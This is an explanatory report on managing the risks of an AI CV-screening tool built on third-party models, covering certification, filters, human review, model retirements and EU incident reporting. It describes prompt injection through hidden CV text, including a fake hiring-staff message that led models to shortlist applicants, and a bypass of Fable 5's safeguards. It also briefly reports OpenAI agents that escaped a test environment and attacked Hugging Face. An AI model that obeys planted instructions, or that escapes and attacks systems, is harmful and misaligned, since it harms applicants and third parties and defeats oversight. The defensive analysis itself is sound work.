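A small software firm may prefer to show the retailer a certificate. The best-known one for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. A certification body checks whether the company has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a way to correct problems. The certificate covers the company's management system within a stated scope, not the safety or accuracy of a particular model, and the certifier does not need to see the weights. The integrator could hold one and still have a CV tool that marks down women, although it should then have a procedure for finding and fixing the fault.

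The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance that divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify companies against it, so a company's claim to follow the framework is unverified unless someone outside the company has checked it.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted the framework for general-purpose models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They wrote mainly for developers, who they say should, among other steps, set limits on unacceptable risk, identify foreseeable misuse, have testers attack the model, and report the risks to firms that build on it. An integrator could use this list to question a developer, but Barrett and colleagues warn that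 it does not include all the guidance needed for particular industries or applications.

Their profile also suggests that each organisation in the chain take on the risk management tasks for which it has enough information and ability, or substantially more than the others. For the CV tool, the developer would examine the training data for bias, the integrator would run the name-swap tests, and the retailer would check who gets interviews. This division is sensible and answers a concern that Goh and colleagues raise about their own method, that testing by application builders might shift the burden away from model developers. But the profile is voluntary, so a developer can ignore its share without penalty.

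Some newer schemes set standards for the assessment itself. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including that evaluators have enough technical access to assess what they are examining. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI. A report that follows AEF-1 describes how the evaluators worked, but following the standard doesn't mean the model did well.

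Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think current audits reach the first level at most, and that the top two are not yet feasible. They also expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models, and cite a proposed underwriting standard from the AI Underwriting Company as an early example. A discount would give these businesses a financial reason to choose an audited model, but insurers would base it on their own expected losses, not on the harm to applicants who never sue.

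Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users can make an assessment's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A retailer that receives a certificate should ask which company and model version it covers, what access the assessor had, and whether anyone tested the model on hiring. If nobody did, the $48 name-swap test would give the retailer better evidence about its own applicants.

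## Safeguards a customer can build around the model

If tests show that the CV tool makes mistakes, the integrator cannot repair the model, but it can change the software around the model. It can check a CV before sending it to the model, restrict what the model can do, check its answer, and have a recruiter review the result.

### Filtering the CV

An input filter can catch text that an applicant has hidden from human readers in a CV, such as an instruction in white type to give full marks. The software extracts this text with the rest of the CV and sends it to the model, which may follow the instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

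*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden text in about 1% of 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting software company hireEZ. In more than 90% of those CVs, the hidden text contained only lists of skills or invented experience meant to match the job advertisement, with no instructions. Some dated from 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening.

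Zhang and colleagues then ran three general-purpose filters on 10,000 of these CVs, 100 of which had hidden text. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested similar filters on synthetic CVs containing an explicit instruction to shortlist the applicant. The false-alarm rates below for real CVs are calculated from the share of flags that were correct, which Zhang and colleagues report.

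| Filter | Real CVs: caught | Real CVs: false alarms | Synthetic CVs: caught | Synthetic CVs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 5% | Under 0.1% | 58% | 0% |
| PromptArmor | 7% | Under 0.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DataSentinel | 87% | Over 90% | 100% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 41% |

Prompt Guard does much worse on real CVs, probably because it looks for instructions, while applicants who hide text mostly hide keywords. DataSentinel flags nearly every CV, so it catches nearly all of the ones with hidden text.

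False alarms matter a lot when few CVs contain an attack. Suppose 1% of the retailer's 20,000 CVs carry hidden instructions, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the other CVs. It stops 180 attacks, misses 20 and wrongly flags 396 applicants, so only 31% of its flags are right. Catching every attack would raise that share only to 34%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 65%.

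At the rates Zhang and colleagues found, however, only about 14 of the 20,000 CVs would contain explicit instructions. The same filter would catch about 13 of them and still wrongly flag 400 applicants, so about 3% of its flags would be correct. An integrator that automatically rejected flagged CVs would therefore turn away far more honest applicants than cheats.

Filters designed for CVs work better. Zhang and colleagues built one that looks for tiny or nearly invisible text, then has a language model judge whether the text is an attempt at manipulation. About 86% of its flags were right, and at $0.0001 per CV it would cost the integrator $2 a year. A second filter compares images of the pages with the extracted text. It was right 93% of the time but would cost $268 a year. False alarms came from things like decorative text and fragments of watermarks.

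The amount of hidden text these two filters miss is less certain. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 CVs that both filters had passed and found no hidden text. By the 3/n rule for tests that find nothing, up to 3% of the passed CVs could still contain some, which would be more than the filters found.

The integrator can reduce the harm from false alarms by deleting the hidden text and scoring the rest of the CV. An honest applicant then loses only a decorative line and is still considered for the job. But this doesn't help against an applicant who lies in the visible text, since the filter cannot check whether someone really managed a shop for six years.

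### Instructions in the system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest safeguard to change. The integrator can put markers around the CV and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. This adds a few words to each request and takes minutes to set up.

In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) reports that this method stopped every attack in a set of 104 synthetic documents, while filters alone let 16.7% of attacks succeed. But Barach tested it on a simulated screening program designed to obey only instructions outside the markers, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works on real models.

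Liu and colleagues used a real model, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Their hidden text was written to look like a message from the company's hiring staff. The model shortlisted every applicant who used it, whether the prompt contained a warning, markers or neither. Repeating the original instructions after the CV reduced the attack's success rate only to 96%.

Larger models resist crude attacks better. Without added defences, simple hidden instructions worked on GPT-4.1 in 18–29% of CVs, but the fake message from hiring staff worked in 98%. With the newer GPT-5.6, the fake message worked 61% of the time on average across four tasks, including CV screening. These results suggest that an integrator cannot rely on the model's training or on a warning in the prompt.

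A warning also doesn't protect against hidden keywords. If an applicant hides the words "stock control" and "team leadership", there is no instruction for the model to ignore, and it may count them as skills.

### Limits on data and tools

The integrator can enforce some rules in ordinary software instead of asking the model to follow them. For example, if the model scores job applicants' CVs and age should not affect the score, the software can delete birth dates before it sends the CVs to the model. This is more reliable than telling the model to disregard age, but the model may still infer age from a graduation date. Deleting that as well would hide how recent a qualification is, which may matter for the job.

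The software can also send each CV in a separate request. If it sent twenty together, one could contain a hidden instruction to mark down the other nineteen applicants. Separate requests cost more because the software has to send the job advertisement and the system prompt every time.

Limits matter more if the model can act through other programs. A CV tool that could send email and search the applicant database might follow a hidden instruction to invite one applicant or reveal another's address. The integrator can give the model access only to the current CV and have other software send invitations after a recruiter approves them, which prevents both outcomes even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

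Restricting the tool's permissions makes it less convenient, since recruiters have to approve steps it could have taken itself. An integrator under pressure to automate more may gradually widen the permissions until they offer little protection. Even strict permissions cannot prevent a wrong score, because the tool is supposed to produce scores.

### Filtering the answer

Simple rules can handle much of the output filtering for the CV tool. The software can reject an answer that has no score, a score above 100 or a justification that mentions pregnancy, and then ask the model again. These rules cost almost nothing to run, but they cannot detect a score of 41 that should have been 75.

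Commercial filters mostly screen for content such as hate, violence, sex and self-harm. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety on 1,250 prompts, many of them deliberately harmful, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 had answered. The table gives the results as a share of all prompts.

| Where the filter was | Harmful answers shown | Useful, harmless answers shown |
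|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3.7% | 94.0% |
| Input only | 1.3% | 47.8% |
| Output only | 2.4% | 85.7% |
| Input and output | 1.0% | 45.8% |

The output filter blocked 120 answers, of which only 16 were harmful, and let another 30 harmful answers through. Most of the 104 harmless answers it blocked were replies to harmful prompts that the model had already handled safely. The input filter prevented a far larger number of useful answers because it blocked such prompts before the model could respond.

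Filtering would affect ordinary users much less. When Hu and colleagues replayed about 150,000 real requests, filtering both input and output blocked 0.15% of them, and filtering only the output blocked 0.11%. Each call to the Azure filter took one to two seconds on average, a delay that would annoy someone chatting with a model but hardly matter to a recruiter waiting for a ranked list.

A customer can also have a second model rewrite blocked answers. Hu and colleagues tried this in the test with 1,250 prompts, then ran the filter again. The share of useful answers rose to 95.0%, and the same 30 harmful answers got through.

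Filters vary widely in how many workplace violations they catch. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters on examples that included discriminatory hiring and breaches of privacy. Azure's filter caught less than 3% of the violations and OpenAI's newer moderation service caught 3–6%, while Amazon's Bedrock filter caught 40–43%. The 3B version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught 87–89%, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about a third of the harmless examples.

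A low false-alarm rate can be misleading because the filter may still miss many violations. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless prompts and Meta's Llama Guard 4 only 0.1%. But Llama Guard 4 caught only 24–28% of the workplace violations in Kang and colleagues' test. *Safety-Flag* (2026) likewise found that dedicated filters raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models but can miss more harmful content outside the categories they cover.

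People can also write text to deceive a filter. Kang and colleagues added misleading passages to workplace examples that five leading filters had all caught. The 5B version of Granite Guardian then missed 99% of them, and WildGuard, the most resistant of the five, missed 35%.

Integrators should choose a filter by testing it on their own material. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner doesn't want it to discuss self-harm at all. A standard filter may pass a sympathetic, harmless reply on the subject because the owner's rule isn't built into the filter.

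### Human approval

A recruiter can detect problems that a filter cannot, such as an inexplicably low score for a strong applicant, but it is less certain that recruiters do detect them.

The University of Washington (2025) reported an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 kinds of job with help from a simulated AI. The applicants were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates without AI, but tended to favour whichever group the AI favoured. According to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, they followed a biased AI up to 90% of the time, and even people who thought the AI was poor changed their choices.

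Professionals did not do much better in an experiment by the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. A retailer therefore cannot treat frequent overrides as proof that its recruiters catch errors. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

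Evidence from a working recruitment service is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They compared women's and men's chances of being selected from its CV database as a ratio, where 1 means equal chances.

| Who selected the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone, using its top recommendations | 0.70 |
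| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters searching without the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters using the AI's list and then searching themselves | 0.85 |

Recruiters chose when to use the AI, so differences between the vacancies may explain part of the result. A ratio closer to 1 does not prove that they chose better candidates. The conditions also favoured careful review, since the recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy and could search for people the AI had not recommended. A recruiter at the retailer who reads only the 30 top-ranked CVs cannot select anyone ranked lower.

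The retailer can measure how well its recruiters catch errors. It could take 50 old applications that experienced recruiters agree on, attach deliberately wrong scores and see how many its reviewers correct. If they correct 20, they catch 40% of the errors. At that rate, if the tool scored 400 qualified applicants too low in a year, reviewers would miss about 240 of them even if they read every CV.

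Recruiters would probably catch more errors if they judged a random sample of CVs, including low-ranked ones, before seeing the scores.

### Keeping a log

A log helps the integrator find the cause of a wrong score and prevent another, though only after the first has happened. It should record the text sent to the model, the system prompt, the model version, any filter decisions, the score and what the recruiter did with it. If the software deletes hidden text, the log should record the deletion and keep the original. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the applicant tried to cheat or the filter removed something harmless.

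Storage is cheap, since at 50 kilobytes per application a year's entries would take up about one gigabyte. The larger burden is protecting another copy of 20,000 people's personal data and deleting it when it is no longer needed. A log is also of little use unless someone reads it. For example, if the integrator checked how scores changed each week, it might notice that applications from one job site had suddenly started to score badly because the site had changed its CV format.

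### Fine-tuning and its effect on safety

Customers fine-tune a model when prompting alone doesn't give them the results they want, such as answers in a consistent format, better handling of specialist terms, or good results from a smaller and cheaper model. The integrator might train the model on 2,000 past CVs scored by experienced recruiters, so that it learns how they weigh shop experience against qualifications.

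Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* notes that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. Some customers may use it to remove safeguards on purpose, even without access to the model's weights. But Qi and others (2023, cited by Goh and colleagues) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. This can happen because fine-tuning changes the same weights that the developer adjusted to make the model safe.

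A developer therefore cannot solve the problem just by screening customers' training data for harmful examples. The integrator should repeat its safety tests on the fine-tuned model, even if the original passed them. For the CV tool, the tests should include hidden instructions, since training on thousands of CVs might also weaken the model's resistance to such instructions.

OpenAI's customers will soon have less reason to worry about this, because the company is winding down self-serve fine-tuning. They will also lose the ability to correct faults that way. Customers can still fine-tune Google's models to correct faults, but they still face the risk.

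### Safeguards that stay with the developer

The customer cannot monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is using an applicant's sex, or edit the weights to remove a bias, because the ordinary APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer either. Fine-tuning comes closest to editing the weights, but the customer chooses only the training examples and some settings, not which parts of the model change. The filters that Microsoft and Amazon sell check only text, not the model's internal activity.

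API customers also cannot add defences against prompt injection that require retraining the model in ways the developer does not offer. Such defences may help less than expected. Liu and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign 8B, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in documents, and the fake message from hiring staff still succeeded with every CV. The larger version of Meta SecAlign may be more resistant.

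A customer can monitor the internal activity of a second model whose weights are public. Hu and colleagues did this with the small open model Qwen3-4B to decide how to rewrite blocked answers. Reading the activity took about 0.06 seconds per answer, compared with 13 seconds when they asked a language model to make the same decisions. An integrator could use this method to build a fast filter for CVs, but the filter would show only how the second model responds to a CV, not why the developer's model gave it a low score.

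## Model updates, retirements and loss of access

Suppose the integrator tests the CV tool in January, corrects what it can and shows the retailer good results. Those results apply only to the model it tested. By June the developer may have replaced that model, changed the filters around it or stopped offering it.

### How long a version lasts

Some model names always point to a recent model, so an integrator's stability depends partly on which name it uses in its requests. Google, for example, moved the name "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. An integrator that used this name would have changed models twice in four months without changing its own software. Using a pinned version prevents such changes until the developer retires that version.

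OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* set minimum notice periods for retiring models. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* shows that Google's notice has varied by model.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, perhaps two weeks for previews | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Varies |
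| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Go to a newer model in several recent cases |
| Recent example | GPT-5: announced 11 June 2026, ends 11 December | Claude Sonnet 4.5: announced 30 September 2026, ended 30 November | Gemini 2.5 Pro: announced 2 November 2026, rerouted from 1 December |

Besides giving 60 days' notice, Anthropic publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each model, which helps customers plan further ahead. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and should last at least until 9 June 2027. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January, three months later, although its six-month notice rule appears to cover both. A customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the company was ending them "without required notice". Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown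 date.

Google's practice of rerouting requests from one model to another is the most worrying for a tested product. Google's *Gemini deprecations* used to describe a model that had been shut down as "completely turned off". In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 1 December, it gave two weeks' notice that requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October as its most capable model, would go to Gemini 4 Carbon. Rerouting spares customers an outage, but the CV tool would go on scoring applicants with a model that nobody had tested for that task. Failed requests would be safer for hiring, because the integrator would notice them within minutes.

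Cloud platforms that host another company's models can set their own retirement dates. Amazon Bedrock does this for Claude, and Anthropic advises customers of cloud platforms to look up the dates instead of waiting for an email. The cloud company DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice but may vary this for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its *Model Support Policy*. Retirement dates can also differ between one company's own services. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asked why the model had no shutdown date on Google's developer API but would retire on 20 October 2026 on its cloud platform. Companies sometimes postpone retirements too. Google moved the retirement of an image model from October 2026 to March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

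### Detecting a change that nobody announced

A host may also alter a model without renaming it, for example by storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation) to save money. Customers can detect such changes by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which tracked performance on questions with short answers. But a model's accuracy on such questions can stay the same while its longer answers change.

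A model's answers vary from run to run, so one changed answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing the whole range of answers to test whether two sets could plausibly have come from the same model.

To use it, the integrator would choose 25 CVs on the day it approves the model, collect ten answers to each and save all 250. A month later it would collect 250 more. It would then compare pairs of answers to the same CV, character by character, and record the share of positions at which they match. Averaging these shares gives three figures: the similarity among the old answers, among the new answers, and between old and new. The test combines them as

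D = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

where S is the average similarity. Statisticians call D an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy. If the model has not changed, an old answer should resemble a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so D should be close to zero. Suppose the old answers match one another at 40% of positions, the new ones at 44%, and old and new at only 30%. Then D = 0.40 + 0.44 − 0.60 = 0.24.

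To test whether chance could produce a value that large, the integrator pools the 500 answers, splits them at random into two groups and calculates D again. It repeats this 1,000 times. If only three of the splits give a D of 0.24 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the integrator should conclude that the answers have changed.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on open models they had altered themselves. With ten answers per prompt, it detected quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%, though it was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in the model's numerical precision. It detected a model fine-tuned on computer code more than half the time, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected every complete swap of one model for another except some between closely related Llama models, which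 it detected about three-quarters of the time.

They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, including all four of Perplexity's services and three of Amazon Bedrock's. Perplexity's version of one small model differed from the original about as much as a different company's model would have. Only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that could alter the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services all passed, but the researchers did not tell any provider about the work before publishing it.

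An integrator that uses a closed model has no published weights to compare against. It can compare the model's current answers with ones it saved earlier, or a host's answers with those from the developer's API. It can make either comparison only if it starts while the old version is still available.

The test would also need adjusting for the CV tool. Because it compares characters, it would treat a score of 72 as equally close to 12 and 73, since each pair shares one digit. The integrator should therefore also compare the average score that each CV receives. The integrator also can no longer fix the randomness of the answers on every model. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 1 for every service, but Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its API, and Google has deprecated it. A change in the default randomness could therefore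 make the test flag a change even if the weights were the same. That is still worth knowing, because applicants would get less predictable scores.

At two cents per answer, a weekly check would cost $5. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the integrator should expect two or three a year, or about one every two years at the 1% level Gao and colleagues used for commercial services. A genuine alarm does not show that the tool has become worse, so the integrator would have to repeat its hiring tests to find out. In Gao and colleagues' programming tests, differences between answers correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy.

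Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models and found, for example, that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's. It warns that passing does not certify that a seller is supplying the right model, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. If a host changed how the model handles Polish CVs, a test using 25 English CVs might not detect the change.

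### A new model under the hiring tool

Even an announced improvement to a model can disrupt a product built on it. In one of Schnurr's cases, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model behind a retailer's hiring tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. The retailer needs to know how the change affects its applicants, whether or not the law requires a new assessment.

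Suppose the new model ranks applicants in the same order but scores everyone five points lower. A recruiter who reads the 30 top-ranked CVs would see no difference. But if the retailer automatically rejects everyone below 60, and 1,500 of its 20,000 applicants would have scored from 60 to 64 on the old model, the tool now rejects all 1,500. Tests of the new model's ranking would not reveal this, because the problem is the cut-off, which the retailer chose for the old model.

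The vendor can prevent this by running 3,000 past CVs through both models, for $120 in API fees, and checking who crosses the cut-off in either direction. It should do this separately for groups such as older applicants, since the total can stay the same while one group gains and another loses. The retailer can then adjust the cut-off before the switch. This depends on the vendor telling the retailer about the switch, and Schnurr notes that the AI Act largely does not specify how firms should notify one another of modifications. The retailer therefore needs a contract that requires notice, ideally while both models are still available.

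### A recalibrated risk score in a hospital

Schnurr's hospital case is harder because the four AI systems come from different vendors and each passed its own assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate, using stricter thresholds for patients System A rated high-risk. System D uses System C's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

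The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so the update probably does not need a new assessment, but the other systems relied on the old scores.

In a hospital that counts a risk of 10% or more as high, an 80-year-old's estimated risk of serious complications might fall from 12% under the old calibration to 8% under the new one. System C would then classify the patient as low-risk and wait for worse readings before alerting a nurse. System D might then receive a reassuring estimate and suggest an ordinary bed or an earlier discharge. The update would make the patient less safe, even though the new estimate may well be more accurate and nobody has changed the alarm.

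Each vendor could test its own product and miss this. Only the hospital can test the whole chain. It could replay past patients' records with the old and new scores and count how many alarms would come later. To do this, it needs the vendor of System A to supply both sets of scores before the update. Until it finishes testing, it could put every patient on System C's strict thresholds. This would produce more false alarms, which the looser thresholds were meant to reduce, and tired staff may start to ignore them.

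Schnurr leaves open who should be responsible for such a failure. The vendor of System A cannot know every system that uses its score, so the hospital should have to list those systems and name someone to check them after each update. The vendor should have to announce even routine recalibrations, since it cannot tell which ones will affect other systems.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

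In June 2026 customers lost access to a model without notice. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality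 in real time, the company withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic stated that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process, but objected to recalling "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. These technical details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the flaw.

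On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, after about 19 days, but customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there.

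Fable 5 came back under the same name but with a new filter. Anthropic reported that the filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. When the filter blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. A customer that tested Fable 5 on 10 June could therefore get answers from Opus 4.8 in July while still requesting Fable 5.

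Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice didn't help, because it covers planned retirements and no contract can override a government order. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, American users could have kept access, but a European integrator's staff would still have lost it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. For a CV tool, such controls could mean collecting recruiters' nationalities solely to keep the service running.

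### Fallback plans and what they cost in safety

A longer notice period gives the integrator more time to test a replacement, but it can keep a faulty model in use. If a contract required 60 days' notice of every change, a developer that discovered a way around its filter would have to leave the gap open for two months. The contract should let the developer make urgent safety fixes immediately, provided it tells customers the same day what it changed. The integrator can then decide whether to pause the tool.

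The contract between the retailer and the integrator should also list the events that require new tests. For the CV tool, these would include a new model version, a different host, a revised system prompt or filter, and an alarm from the weekly comparison. Testing at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, would also catch changes in the applicants. But if every update triggers three weeks of testing, the integrator has a reason to postpone updates that would make the tool safer. It could run a short set of tests after small changes and the full set after a new model. It should also replace some test CVs each time, or it may keep adjusting the prompt until the tool does well only on those CVs.

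A second supplier protects the retailer from an outage or a suspended account, provided the integrator has tested the second model as thoroughly as the first. This roughly doubles the testing, and a firm with a fixed budget may end up with two half-tested models. Switching models halfway through a vacancy is unfair, because two applicants with the same experience could get different scores depending on the day they applied. The integrator should rescore everyone who applied for that vacancy.

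The second supplier should not be exposed to the same risks as the first. During the June episode, a customer of Fable 5 could have switched to another Claude model, but that would not have helped if Anthropic had closed the customer's account. Switching to another American developer might not have avoided government restrictions either, as the limits on GPT-5.6 showed.

An open-weight model gives the strongest protection against withdrawal, because the integrator can keep its own copy, which nobody can change remotely. A few weeks after the order, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*. To run such a model, the integrator would have to rent or buy computers and take over work the developer would otherwise do, such as monitoring for misuse and repairing safeguards.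 Any faults in the copy would also remain until someone fixed them. Smaller models are cheaper to run but may be easier to manipulate with text hidden in a CV.

For the CV tool, recruiters may be the best fallback. At the retailer's usual rate, about 1,040 people would apply during a 19-day outage. Reading their applications for five minutes each would take about 87 hours, which is inconvenient but manageable for a company that hires all year. The retailer must keep enough recruiters who can judge a CV without a score, and that gets harder the longer it relies on the tool. A hospital that has fitted its staffing to automatic alarms cannot replace the alarms as easily and should practise working without them.

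## Incident reports and legal liability after harm

Suppose the CV tool gives a 57-year-old applicant for a store manager's job a score of 41. She has run shops for twenty years, but the retailer rejects everyone who scores below 60. No single firm has all the records needed to find out what went wrong.

| Firm | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Her application, the score, who reviewed it and who got the job | What text the model received |
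| Integrator | That text, the system prompt, the model version and the answer, if it logged them | Why the model gave that answer |
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, and perhaps the prompt and answer | What the retailer did with the score |

The developer may delete its copy of the prompt after 30 days, or may never have kept one. It may also retire the model version a few months after a job applicant submits her CV, and the integrator can then no longer run the CV on that version.

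While the model version is still available, the integrator can rerun the CV. If ten runs give scores between 37 and 46, the original score of 41 was typical. The integrator could then remove only the applicant's graduation date and run the CV ten more times. If the scores rise above 60, the date was probably lowering her score. This is useful evidence of age bias, and the twenty runs cost 40 cents in total. Only the developer's records can show whether it knew about the problem.

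A developer can also be slow to notice harm that its own models cause. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If OpenAI missed an attack by hundreds of its own agents, it is unlikely to notice one unfair CV score.

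*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that laws specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace agents. However, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it did there.

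### Reporting a serious incident with the CV tool

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. For the CV tool, the provider is the integrator. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, an incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

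The integrator must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. *Article 73 reporting of serious incidents* sets an outer limit of 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the retailer learns of a serious incident on 1 March but tells the integrator only on 12 March, the integrator may have four days left. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that is still investigating can send an incomplete report first.

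The retailer must tell the integrator about an incident immediately. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the retailer takes over the integrator's reporting duties if the integrator does not answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields. Authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report.

The score of 41 could be reportable if the applicant's age caused it, because EU law prohibits age discrimination in hiring. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of a reportable breach of fundamental rights, and a hiring tool that marks down older applicants is a close parallel. If the software had scrambled her CV instead, the retailer would have lost a good candidate, but probably nobody would have to report it. A single low score rarely shows whether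 age or a scrambled CV caused it.

After reporting an incident, the integrator must investigate it. The integrator must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. It can freeze its own prompt and filters, but the developer can still retire the model during the investigation. The integrator's contract with the developer should therefore provide for access to the old version while an authority is examining it.

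These duties start on 2 December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules for hiring tools, as Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* notes. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* advises companies to prepare early because the Commission's proposed form is long and the deadlines are short.

### Reporting incidents with the most capable models

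Article 73 does not apply to a developer that supplies only the model. If the model poses a systemic risk, Article 55 separately requires its developer to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The developer must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

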